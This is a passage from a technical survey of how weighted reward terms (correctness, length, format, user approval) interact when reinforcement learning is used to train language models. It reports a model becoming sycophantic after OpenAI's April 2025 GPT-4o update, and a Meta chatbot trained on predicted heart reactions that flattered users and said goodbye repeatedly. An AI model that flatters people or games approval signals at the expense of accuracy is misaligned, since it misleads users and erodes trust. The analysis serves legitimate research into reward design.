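Olaleye and colleagues' method, WAS-PO, removes the correlation between the standardised scores before adding them. This operation, called whitening, replaces each score with a component that is uncorrelated with the others but as close as possible to the original score. It does this by multiplying the vector of scores by Σ^(−1/2), the inverse square root of their correlation matrix Σ. The weights then apply to these components.

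For correctness and format with a correlation of 0.6, the components are

- correctness component = 1.19 × correctness − 0.40 × format
- format component = 1.19 × format − 0.40 × correctness

An ordinary weighted sum gives these components weights of Σ^(1/2)w, where w is the vector of stated weights. If the stated weights are 1.0 and 0.3, the resulting weights are 1.04 and 0.60, so the format component gets twice its stated weight. WAS-PO gives the components weights of exactly 1.0 and 0.3.

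Whether the ordinary sum is wrong depends on what a weight means, and Olaleye and colleagues distinguish three readings. A weight can be the price of a raw score, in which case correlation needs no correction and GRPO already follows the stated weights. It can be the weight of a decorrelated component, which is the reading behind WAS-PO. Or it can be the pull that each term should receive, which would require multiplying the weights by Σ^(−1). The table applies each calculation to standardised scores with a correlation of 0.6 and stated weights of 1.0 and 0.3:

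| What the stated weights apply to | Resulting weights on correctness and format | Pull on format |
|---|---|---|
| The scores themselves | 1.00 and 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Decorrelated components | 1.07 and −0.04 | 0.60 |
| The pull on each term | 1.28 and −0.47 | 0.30 |

In the last two rows, format has a negative weight, so between two equally correct responses, the one with worse format gets the higher advantage. Training still favours good format overall, because correct responses tend to be well formatted and correctness has a large weight.

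With WAS-PO, the weight on the lighter of two terms is

(a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) − (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ))

As the correlation approaches 1, the second fraction grows without limit. The weight turns negative when

ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²)

This threshold is 0.55 for weights of 1.0 and 0.3, and 0.8 for weights of 1.0 and 0.5. With equal weights it is 1, so no reversal occurs.

If a designer chose the weights to set how much of one term is worth giving up for another, whitening overrides that choice, as GDPO does. Whitening is more appealing when two terms measure the same quality and the designer never meant to count it twice. But these terms are also the most correlated and the most likely to produce a reversal. Olaleye and colleagues advise merging such terms or leaving them unwhitened.

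Bai and colleagues had already used whitening for LongCat-Flash, with equal weights. Three of its four tasks had only two terms. If two terms have equal weights and equal variance, whitening multiplies both weights by 1/√(1 + ρ), which does not change the trade between them. On those tasks, whitening would mainly have changed the size of the updates, making them smaller where the terms were positively correlated. They report better instruction following and writing, but they also changed how each score was normalised, so whitening may explain little of the improvement.

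### A reversed format term

Olaleye and colleagues saw the format weight turn negative when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Correctness started with a weight of 1.0 and format with 0.3, and only correct answers could earn the format reward. At step 10, about 67.5% of answers were correct and 66.6% were both correct and well formatted, so the correlation between the two rewards was about 0.98. At that correlation, WAS-PO's weights are 2.94 for correctness and −2.01 for format.

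From these shares, one can work out what each kind of answer earned. The advantages below use scores standardised over the batch and leave out the final rescaling:

| Answer | Share at step 10 | Ordinary sum | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, well formatted | 66.6% | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Correct, badly formatted | 0.9% | +0.3 | +4.9 |
| Wrong | 32.5% | −1.9 | −1.4 |

Well-formatted correct answers still had a positive advantage, so the pull on format was positive and the first-order formula predicts that the format reward will rise. But the few badly formatted correct answers gained far more, and they became more common until they dominated. The format reward fell from 0.666 at step 10 to 0.277 at step 50 and 0.132 at step 500, while accuracy rose from 0.675 to 0.806. Under GDPO, format reward and accuracy both reached 0.863. Leaving out the format did not reduce the policy's accuracy, because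 the checker accepted the last number in a response when it found no formatted answer.

As badly formatted answers spread, the correlation dropped to about 0.41 at step 50 and 0.19 at step 500. WAS-PO kept reversing the format term because it relied on a moving average of the correlation that updated slowly. Starting from 0.98, this average could not fall below the 0.55 threshold before step 58 unless new batches had negative correlations. It had probably fallen below 0.55 well before step 500, which would have made the format weight positive again. It is unclear why the format reward did not recover.

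### Higher training reward without better accuracy

The tool-calling results were less dramatic. Olaleye and colleagues trained the same model with terms for accuracy, format, length and the structure of the call, and paid the last three only when accuracy was above zero. Training reward is the weighted sum of the terms, averaged over the run:

| Terms | Training reward, GDPO | Training reward, WAS-PO | Held-out accuracy, GDPO | Held-out accuracy, WAS-PO |
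|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| Three | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| Four | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

With three and four reward terms, WAS-PO raised training reward by about 4%, and it did so in all ten paired runs, but held-out accuracy did not improve. With four terms, about two-thirds of the gain in training reward came from the three minor terms, which largely reflected whether accuracy was above zero. Olaleye and colleagues do not recommend the method for improving held-out accuracy.

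In these runs, the estimated correlation between format and length reached 1.000 at times, yet no run collapsed. The length score could vary only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among answers that earned it, so the policy had little to gain from lowering it. In the mathematics runs, the policy could give up the format reward entirely. The harm from a reversed weight seems to depend on how far and how easily the policy can lower the term.

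All these results come from one 1.5B model and batches of 32 rollouts. The mathematics and four-term comparisons used three random seeds each, and only two of the four-term seeds have held-out scores. WAS-PO adds whitening and also normalises over the batch, whereas GDPO normalises within each prompt. Olaleye and colleagues tested these two changes separately only with two reward terms, so the gain with three or four terms may not come from whitening.

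### Correlated reward models and over-optimisation

An earlier concern was that correlation between reward terms affects how far training can raise a learned score before over-optimisation begins, meaning that further increases accompany worse responses. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) examined where over-optimisation begins for a two-part reward in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured the overlap in wording with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text metrics in place of human ratings.

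Training on either score alone first raised quality and then lowered it. A surface fitted to quality as a function of both scores peaked at a different pair of values from the two turning points found separately. Using that peak as the training target gave better results than using the separate turning points.

Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to correlation between the scores. That is plausible, but they studied only one pair of scores and did not vary the correlation. Their experiment is more direct evidence that the safe level of one score depends on the level of the other.

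Their remedy was to adjust the weights during training so that each score reached its target. In one version, a score's weight dropped towards zero once the score met its target, but the intent score kept rising anyway. This is consistent with the formula for the pull, in which a term with zero weight still has a positive pull if it correlates with other terms that the reward favours. Another version allowed negative weights, held both scores near their targets and ended with slightly higher quality. Both versions did better than fixed weights, but setting the targets required repeated access to the measure of true quality.

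In later work, Girgis and colleagues also adjusted weights during training to meet limits in their driving experiments, and the 2026 methods described above change how correlated terms combine in each update. Olaleye and colleagues did not test learned reward models, so their results do not show whether whitening would delay over-optimisation. Whitening could also reverse the effect of the lower-weighted of two reward models trained on similar data. Olaleye and colleagues warn against whitening a safety reward unless the designer prevents its weight from becoming negative.

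## Correctness against length and format in training on checkable tasks

In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer, so the correctness term is fairly reliable. Problems come from the terms that designers add to it. Longer reasoning often improves answers but takes more time and money, so many recipes penalise length. Training then preserves a habit such as checking work only if it adds enough accuracy per token.

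### When a second check is worth its tokens

If a correct answer is worth 1, the net payoff of a second check is

gain in the chance of a correct answer − (charge per token × extra tokens)

With a length penalty of 0.0001 per token, a 2,000-token check lowers the reward by 0.2. To raise the average reward, the check must therefore increase the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. The increase can't exceed the policy's failure rate without the check, so on a problem the policy already solves 85% of the time, even a perfect check adds only 15 points and the average reward falls.

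On harder problems the policy makes more mistakes, but it may also be worse at spotting them. These invented figures compare three kinds of problem:

| Problem | Correct without a check | Mistakes the check fixes | Gain in accuracy | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 60% | 3 points | −0.17 |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 25 points | +0.05 |
| Hard | 10% | 10% | 9 points | −0.11 |

Training discourages checking most strongly on easy problems, where it helps least. A policy that can distinguish medium problems from the others may keep checking those. But if the three kinds of problem are equally common and the policy behaves the same way on all of them, checking lowers the net reward by about 0.08 on average. Training then removes the check from medium problems too, even though it would have raised the net reward there.

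On the hard problems, the check nearly doubles accuracy, from 10% to 19%, but skipping it still yields a higher average reward. A designer who considers that improvement worth 2,000 tokens has set the length penalty too high.

The policy may also learn a shorter check. If 500 tokens work as well as 2,000, the length penalty falls to 0.05. The net effect of checking on reward then becomes +0.20 on medium problems and +0.04 on hard ones, but it is still negative on easy ones, at −0.02.

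The same arithmetic applies to reasoning in general, because each extra token tends to add less reward than the last. *Magistral* (2025) describes how the company Mistral trained its first reasoning models. The developers made small changes to a trained model's parameters and measured how the average reward, before any length penalty, varied with average output length. Between 1,500 and 8,000 tokens, the reward rose with the logarithm of length, so each doubling of length added about the same reward.

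Suppose each doubling of answer length adds 10 percentage points of accuracy. The average reward then peaks where the gain from one more token equals the penalty per token. That length is 0.144 (0.1/ln 2) divided by the penalty. A penalty of 0.0001 puts the peak at about 1,400 tokens, and a penalty of 0.00002 puts it at about 7,200. Setting the penalty five times too high therefore makes answers about a fifth of the intended length. These figures are averages over many problems, and the best length for any one problem may be very different.

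### What a length penalty does to easy and hard problems

Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a length penalty on correct answers. After about 40 steps, accuracy began to collapse. The table compares the model before training with the collapsed model on three mathematics benchmarks, from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to a hard competition for high-school students (AIME):

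| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Tokens before | Accuracy after | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 2,370 | 94.6% | 250 |
| MATH-500 | 93.4% | 5,577 | 86.0% | 507 |
| AIME 2024 | 74.1% | 15,326 | 32.1% | 2,037 |

Answers lost roughly nine-tenths of their tokens on all three benchmarks. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by less than a point, so most of the removed tokens had contributed almost nothing. On AIME, it fell by 42 points. The model seems to have learned to answer every problem briefly, as the calculation above suggests a policy might. Earlier reductions in length lowered accuracy much less. Before the collapse, the same recipe gave 71.9% on AIME with 9,266 tokens.

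The length penalty was small compared with the reward for being correct. A correct answer always earned at least 0.8, and a wrong one earned nothing. Among correct answers, one that was a standard deviation shorter than average scored only about 0.09 more than one that was a standard deviation longer. But the penalty compared each answer with the other correct answers to the same problem. If they all become shorter, their rewards stay the same, and an even shorter answer still scores higher. The pressure to shorten answers therefore continues until mistakes become common enough to offset it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also enlarges the small reward differences caused by length in groups where every answer is correct.

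Word counts give some more direct evidence about checking. Aggarwal and Welleck trained a model, L1, to match a requested length, and found that words associated with self-correction and verification appeared at about twice the rate in its 4,096-token answers as in its 512-token ones. With a small budget, the model cut checking by a larger proportion than it cut the answer as a whole.

Training without a length penalty had the opposite effect. The reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of DeepSeek-R1, had only accuracy and format terms. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first and spiked after step 8,000. Longer responses account for some of this increase, and a model can write "wait" without checking anything, but the increase is consistent with a reward that doesn't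 penalize the length that checking adds.

### Training satisfies the easier term first

Liu and colleagues put much more weight on length in the mathematics experiments they used to test GDPO, the method that normalises each term separately. They trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on competition problems for 500 steps. The reward added 1 for a correct answer and 1 for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens, whether or not it was correct.

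The 1.5B model reached the full score for length within about 100 steps with both GRPO and GDPO, while its correctness score dipped. Correctness then recovered, more fully with GDPO. With GRPO, it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

The length term probably rose first because one simple change was enough to raise it. A policy that already finishes some answers within 4,000 tokens can do so more often, and it gains a full point each time. No single change like this solves hard problems. The habits that help may each add a few percentage points, and training strengthens some of them slowly because they are rare at the start. Once almost every answer is within the limit, the length term hardly varies and correctness drives most of the update. But by then the policy may have lost habits that needed the extra tokens.

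The lasting drop in accuracy was on AIME, the hardest of the five benchmarks. It occurred in all six runs and ranged from 0.4 to 9.1 points, while accuracy on the other four benchmarks mostly held steady or improved. Before training, between 71 and 92% of the models' AIME answers had exceeded 4,000 tokens.

Liu and colleagues then tried to favour correctness by reducing the weight on length. These are the AIME results for the 7B model, which had scored 55.4% before training, with 85.6% of answers over the limit:

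| Length weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO answers over limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO answers over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Reducing the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of answers over the limit, and only 0.25 produced a clear increase. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model tends to maximise the easier term unless the weights differ enough to make up for the difference in difficulty.

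The break-even point offers a simpler explanation. If going over the limit forfeits a length reward of w, it pays only when it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than w. At a weight of 1.0, no improvement is large enough. At 0.5, the extra tokens must add more than 50 points, and at 0.25 more than 25. Few problems are likely to gain that much, so most of the tested weights favour short answers on nearly every problem. To make room for extra reasoning that adds 10 points, the weight would have to be below 0.1, which Liu and colleagues did not try. (These thresholds hold for GRPO. GDPO's depend on how much each term varies in the group.)

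Partial credit for correctness can also weaken a model's incentive to check its work. Magistral's developers tried rewarding a program in proportion to the share of tests it passed, instead of only when it passed all of them. If a check fixes the last two failures out of 20 tests, it adds the full correctness reward under the strict rule but only a tenth of it under the proportional one. Training with partial credit discarded only a third as much data for lack of variation in reward. But answers grew longer more slowly, and the model finished 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The developers suggest that partial credit may have given a false signal by rewarding incorrect programs.

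### Gating the length term on correctness

Gating the length term on correctness addresses the conflict more directly. Liu and colleagues changed the term so that only answers that were both short enough and correct earned it, and a short wrong answer earned nothing.

This changes the break-even rule. Suppose the policy is correct with probability q when it stays within the limit and Q when it goes over. With an ungated term, going over pays when Q − q is more than w. With a gated term, staying within the limit earns q(1 + w) on average, so going over pays when

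Q / q > 1 + w

Extra tokens no longer need to add a fixed number of percentage points. At a weight of 1, they need to more than double the chance of success, which is possible on hard problems and impossible on problems that the policy already solves more than half the time. The table gives average rewards for a hard problem, where extra tokens raise accuracy from 10% to 30%, and an easy one, where they raise it from 90% to 95%:

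| Length term | Hard, short | Hard, long | Easy, short | Easy, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| Gated | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.95 |

The reward now favours long answers on the hard problem and short ones on the easy problem, although the weights are the same.

The results for the 7B model fit this. With GDPO, gating raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's 55.4% before training, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. On the easier MATH benchmark, that share rose only from 0.1% to 1.4%, and accuracy did not change. With GRPO, gating raised AIME accuracy by less (from 50.2% to 53.3%) and the share of answers over the limit by more (from 2.1% to 29.2%).

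Reducing the weight of the gated term had a clearer effect. With GDPO, lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.75 raised the share of AIME answers over the length limit from 12.3% to 31.9%, and accuracy fell slightly, to 56.0%. At weights of 0.5 and 0.25, accuracy returned to 57.7%, with about 32% of answers over the limit. Across all five benchmarks, lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.25 added 0.8 points of accuracy but almost tripled the share of answers over the limit. The full weight seems better for most purposes.

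When the length term is gated on correctness, a wrong answer scores the same at 500 tokens as at 8,000, so the reward does nothing to shorten attempts that will fail. Gating also makes the correctness and length terms positively correlated, which matters for methods that respond to correlation.

Liu and colleagues left a different easy term ungated in their programming experiments. They first trained the 7B model with a term for the share of tests passed and a gated length term, then added a reward of 1 for any program that ran without an error, whether or not it passed its tests. With GDPO, this reduced the share of programs that produced errors on the CodeContests benchmark from 13.2% to 2.5%. The effect on correctness depended on the algorithm. The share of tests passed fell by 0.2 to 3.3 points on all four benchmarks with GDPO, but rose on three of the four with GRPO.

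### When training discourages a correct answer

Even with gating, training can make correct answers less likely. Suppose four rollouts are correct, and three receive the full reward of 1 while the fourth receives 0.6 because it is long. The mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is about 0.17. GRPO gives the three short answers advantages of +0.58 and the long one −1.73, so every token in the long answer becomes less likely, including the tokens of its sound reasoning.

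The sign of the long correct answer's advantage depends on the rewards of the other rollouts. Adding two wrong answers with a reward of 0 lowers the mean to 0.6, which makes the long answer's advantage zero. With more wrong answers, it becomes positive. A length penalty is therefore most likely to discourage long correct answers on problems that the policy usually solves.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, argue that length penalties damage accuracy mainly because they can give correct but long answers a negative advantage. In their example, three of six answers are correct, and the penalty reduces the rewards of the correct ones to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The longest correct answer's advantage falls from 1 to −0.17.

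If the policy can solve the problem in fewer tokens, the length term is working as intended when it makes the long solution rarer, and wrong answers still get much lower advantages. But the update can also do harm, because the long solution may contain steps that the policy needs on harder problems, and training makes those steps less likely there too.

*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) compares variants that shorten responses by about a third on open-ended tasks, which a learned reward model scores. Its main quality measure fell to 83.4% when length could make a positive advantage negative, and to 74.6% when brevity could offset a negative advantage. Rewarding brevity in bad answers therefore did more damage than penalising length in good ones. If the same is true of mathematics, gating the brevity reward on correctness is a higher priority than protecting long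 correct answers.

### DRPO, GRPO-λ and GR³

Three methods try to shorten answers without losing accuracy, and they treat the group of four correct answers quite differently.

DRPO compares the lengths of correct answers only with one another. Each correct answer gets a positive weight that shrinks as the answer gets longer, while training lowers the probability of wrong answers whatever their length. Suppose the maximum length is 8,000 tokens, three correct answers have 1,000 tokens each and a fourth has 5,000. At the mildest setting that Li, Chen and colleagues tested, the short answers get weights of about 1.19 and the long one 0.44. At the strongest setting, the long answer's weight is about 0.01. The long answer can still lose probability as the short ones gain it, but training doesn't directly lower the probability of its tokens.

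With a 7B model, DRPO reduced the average answer from 3,053 to 1,502 tokens, and accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks fell by 2.6%. An earlier method that puts a length penalty into the ordinary advantage shortened answers less, from 2,975 to 1,841 tokens, and its accuracy fell by 7.1%. These results support separating correct answers from wrong ones, but DRPO also uses a different training objective, so the separation may not account for the whole difference.

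The results by difficulty match the break-even calculation. On GSM8K, DRPO shortened the 7B model's answers from 969 to 261 tokens, and accuracy fell by only 0.6%. Accuracy fell more on harder benchmarks. In the examples Li, Chen and colleagues examined, the trained model could still reflect on its work but went back and forth less.

Dai and colleagues proposed GRPO-λ to prevent the collapse in their experiment. It applies the length penalty only where the policy already does well. It ranks the groups in each batch by their share of correct answers. Correct answers in the top 20% of groups lose reward for length, and in the other groups the reward depends only on correctness.

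The group of four correct answers would probably be in the top 20%, so its long answer would still get a negative advantage. GRPO-λ keeps the length penalty on problems the policy usually solves and removes it from the rest. After 100 steps, its accuracy on AIME was still 74.4%, while accuracy with the plain penalty had fallen to 32.1%. It also used 43% fewer tokens than the original model. One weakness is that the top 20% is relative to the batch, so in a batch of very hard problems the penalty would still apply to some that the policy usually fails.

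Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the reward by a length factor instead of subtracting a penalty. Their method, GR³, uses

reward × 1 / (1 + 0.33 × length / average length in the group)

A correct answer of average length earns about 0.75, and one twice as long earns about 0.60. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length because the length term multiplies the correctness score, so length changes the reward only for correct answers. Multiplication also works when tasks are scored between 0 and 1, with no simple right-or-wrong result to check. When Li, Lou and colleagues subtracted a length penalty instead, it hurt the task reward at every strength they tried.

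GR³ can still give long correct answers negative advantages. If half the answers in a group are correct, a correct answer must be roughly five times the average length before this happens. If 15 out of 16 are correct, being about a quarter longer than average is enough. Li, Lou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and discard groups in which every answer gets the maximum reward, which would include the group of four.

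The table compares each method with similar training that had no length term:

| Method | Model and test | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRPO | 7B, four mathematics benchmarks | 3,053 → 1,502 | 2.6% lower |
| GRPO-λ | 8B, AIME 2024 | 15,154 → 8,714 | 72.7% → 74.4% |
| GR³ | 7B, AIME 2024 | 11,079 → 7,923 | 57.1% → 60.1% |

The models, token limits and benchmarks differ, so these figures don't rank the methods. They suggest that a model can use roughly 30 to 50% fewer tokens with little or no loss of accuracy. GR³ didn't improve accuracy on every benchmark. With the 7B model, it scored 41.6% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 42.4% for GRPO.

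Gating a length penalty on correctness may not be enough to protect accuracy. Li, Lou and colleagues tested a penalty that applied only to correct answers and compared each one's length with the group's average. AIME accuracy was 41.3%, about the same as with GRPO, but accuracy on the easier MATH-500 fell from 87.2% to 60.5%. Such a penalty applies far more often to problems the policy usually solves than to those it seldom solves, and here it removed so much reasoning from the easier problems that the model began to fail them. A twentyfold smaller penalty still left MATH-500 accuracy 11 points below GRPO's, perhaps because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty in groups where every answer is correct.

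### Exchange rates in published recipes

Published rewards differ widely in how much weight they give to length and other secondary terms relative to correctness. Magistral's developers gave 0.1 for the required format and another 0.9 for a correct answer. They added 0.1 if the question, reasoning and answer were all in the same language, and subtracted up to 0.1 as the response approached the maximum length. *MAGE* (2026), which trains agents to play games, gives +10 for a win and −10 for a loss, with small penalties for invalid actions and long responses.

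Dividing each term by the value of success gives the improvement in success rate that would offset it:

| Model | Event | Change in reward | Equivalent change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral | One language throughout | +0.1 | 11 points |
| Magistral | Reaching the maximum length | −0.1 | 11 points |
| L1-Exact | Missing the target by 1,000 tokens | −0.3 | 30 points |
| MAGE | Invalid action | −0.5 | 2.5 points |
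| MAGE | Reaching the maximum length | −1 | 5 points |
| GDPO's mathematics models | Exceeding 4,000 tokens | −1 | 100 points |

The length at which a length penalty begins matters as much as its size. Magistral's penalty was zero until the response came near the limit, and the developers twice raised the length at which it began, from 16,000 to 24,000 and then 32,000 tokens, because they wanted answers to keep growing. Below that length, checking an answer a second time raises the expected reward if it makes a correct answer any more likely. A useless check doesn't lower the reward, so the reward doesn't train the policy to drop it.

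L1's length penalty was much steeper, but L1-Exact, the version trained to match the requested length exactly, scored only about 1% below the same model trained without length constraints. Most of the difference was on AIME, where the unconstrained model could write very long answers.

Aggarwal and Welleck then trained L1-Max, for which the target length is an upper limit. Its reward multiplies correctness by a length score, so a wrong answer gets no reward, however short it is. L1-Max matched the unconstrained model and sometimes used half as many tokens as L1-Exact. Multiplying the scores may have helped, but L1-Max also had 120 more training steps and could use fewer tokens on easy problems.

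An exchange rate limits how much accuracy a model will learn to give up for another reward term, but the actual loss can be much smaller. DeepSeek-R1's reward, for example, includes a term for the share of words in the target language. If a correct answer is worth 1, moving a tenth of the words into that language is worth as much as 10 percentage points of accuracy. The developers tested the term on a 7B model, which mixed languages more and more during training without it. Adding the term kept the language consistent, with about the same mathematics scores and slightly lower coding scores. The model could usually reason almost as well in one language as in two, so it lost far less accuracy than the exchange rate allowed.

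Magistral's language term also seems to have done little harm to accuracy, since the developers report that performance on reasoning tasks held up. The trained model reasoned in the language of each question and scored 73.6% on AIME in English and between 63.7% and 69.3% in six other languages. The gap between English and the other languages was similar before training, so the language term probably isn't the main cause.

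### Format and correctness together

Following a required format usually takes few tokens, so a format term need not compete with correctness, but this depends on how much reward a wrong answer can get. According to *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025), a policy tends to collect the format reward on problems where correct answers are rare and good format is easy. Lowering the score for a well-formatted wrong answer, even below zero, does not help if the other scores fall by the same amount, because only the differences between scores affect training. For example, scores of 1, 0.1 and 0 for a correct answer, a well-formatted wrong one and a badly formatted one give the same incentives as 0.9, 0 and −0.1.

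Magistral's reward gives 0 to a badly formatted response without checking its answer. A formatting mistake therefore lowers the expected reward by 0.1 on a problem that the policy never solves, but by 0.64 on one that it solves 60% of the time. Most of the pressure to use the right format comes from the possible loss of the correctness reward, so the format term can stay small.

A small experiment on GSM8K shows the two terms rising together. It trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 problems with three different rewards. The format term required the final answer to be inside a pair of tags:

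| Reward | Correct answers | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 22.8% → 2.5% | 43.8% → 100% |
| Accuracy only | 25.8% → 33.5% | 39.0% → 6.2% |
| 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × format | 25.8% → 32.5% | 39.0% → 83.8% |

When the model was rewarded only for accuracy or only for format, it almost lost the other. Rewarding both improved accuracy nearly as much as rewarding accuracy alone, and it improved the format too. Adding tags takes only a few tokens and doesn't prevent the model from working out the answer. With weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for format, using the format would increase the total reward unless it reduced accuracy by more than 43 percentage points (0.3/0.7).

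The experiment ran each reward only once and tested the model on 50 problems, so small differences mean little. After 20 steps of the combined run, format had reached 64.5%, while accuracy had slipped to 22.3% before it recovered. The easier term improved first, as in the GDPO experiments, but with so few problems the dip in accuracy could be chance.

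## User approval and style against accuracy in training on preferences

When no program can check the answer, the main reward term is usually a score learned from human preferences. People like accurate answers, but they also like warm, lively or flattering ones, so training can raise the score through habits unrelated to accuracy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Its responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

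OpenAI attributed the problem to a combination of changes in the update, which included new ways to use user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. The feedback change added a reward term based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

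OpenAI called this an early assessment and published too little detail to confirm it. It did not say what the primary signal measured, what weight each term had, or how flattering responses scored on each one, and it did not report a training run without the ratings term. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from earlier that week, gave the simpler explanation that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

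### How changes that each look safe can add up

OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately before combining them into one model, and each of these changes had looked beneficial in its own test. Some invented figures show how such changes can still favour flattery when combined. Suppose the primary reward scores flattering responses 0.10 lower on average than other responses to the same prompt. One team adds a ratings term that, after weighting, scores them 0.06 higher. Another team adds training prompts with more personal conversations, where the primary reward scores flattery only 0.05 lower. Flattery still scores lower with either change alone, but if the ratings term has the same effect on the new prompts, flattery scores 0.01 higher there.

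| Training | Primary reward | User ratings | Net payoff of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | −0.10 | none | −0.10 |
| With the ratings term | −0.10 | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| With the new prompts | −0.05 | none | −0.05 |
| With both | −0.05 | +0.06 | +0.01 |

Flattery still becomes rarer with either change alone, but it becomes more common with both. A test that looks for an increase in flattery would therefore miss either change on its own, even though each uses up at least half of the margin. Only calculating the net payoff would reveal this.

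The primary signal may also have lost influence more directly. If the weights must add up to 1, giving 0.3 to user ratings cuts the primary weight to 0.7, and the loss from flattery shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07 before the ratings add anything. With GRPO, a ratings term that varies a lot increases the standard deviation the code divides by, so differences in the primary reward count for less in each update. OpenAI's description is consistent with any of these.

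OpenAI's checks before launch had a related weakness. In an A/B test, the company gave a small group of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. One measure was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the new reward term had trained the model to improve, so a good result on it was weak evidence that the update had no bad side effects. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update because users seemed to like the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

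### An approval reward with published weights

Meta has published the kind of figures that OpenAI left out. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a response with a heart, which happens for about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a 70B Llama 3 model, with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

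| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% higher | 4% lower | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% higher | 16% lower | 2.8% |

An A/B test that counted only heart reactions would have favoured the version whose helpfulness had fallen the most. This supports the suspicion that OpenAI's A/B test was a poor way to check the effects of rewarding user approval.

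The word "bye" became more common because people often add a heart as they end a conversation. In the reward model's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. At the highest weight on hearts, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions with a weight on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

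Yet the farewells probably account for few of the extra hearts. If 2.1% more responses contain "bye" and each is twice as likely to receive a heart, the heart rate rises by about 0.002 percentage points, whereas the actual rise was 0.028 points. Most of the gain presumably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed. A habit can spread even if it contributes very little to the total, provided that nothing penalises it.

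Han and colleagues used a separate set of prompts for each reward, so a needless goodbye on a prompt scored for hearts was not penalised for being unhelpful. Training on the helpfulness prompts could discourage such goodbyes only indirectly, because all the prompts were used to train the same model. Han and colleagues suggest optimising for hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, a form of gating, but did not test this. They also found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses, so it would do little to prevent cheerful but wrong answers.

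### How strongly people prefer agreement

Human feedback favours flattery less strongly and less consistently than GPT-4o might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far responses agreed with the user in three datasets of human comparisons. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. In all three, the most common result was that the two responses agreed with the user equally.

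These averages do not show that the gap can differ in sign between datasets. When the user made an invalid claim about morality or personal relationships, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. A reward model trained on the first dataset would probably favour agreement in such cases, and one trained on the second would slightly discourage it. The weights of a composite reward would not show either effect.

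Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a reward model could still learn a general link between agreement and reward from those cases. Shapira and colleagues' covariance theorem describes this kind of association.

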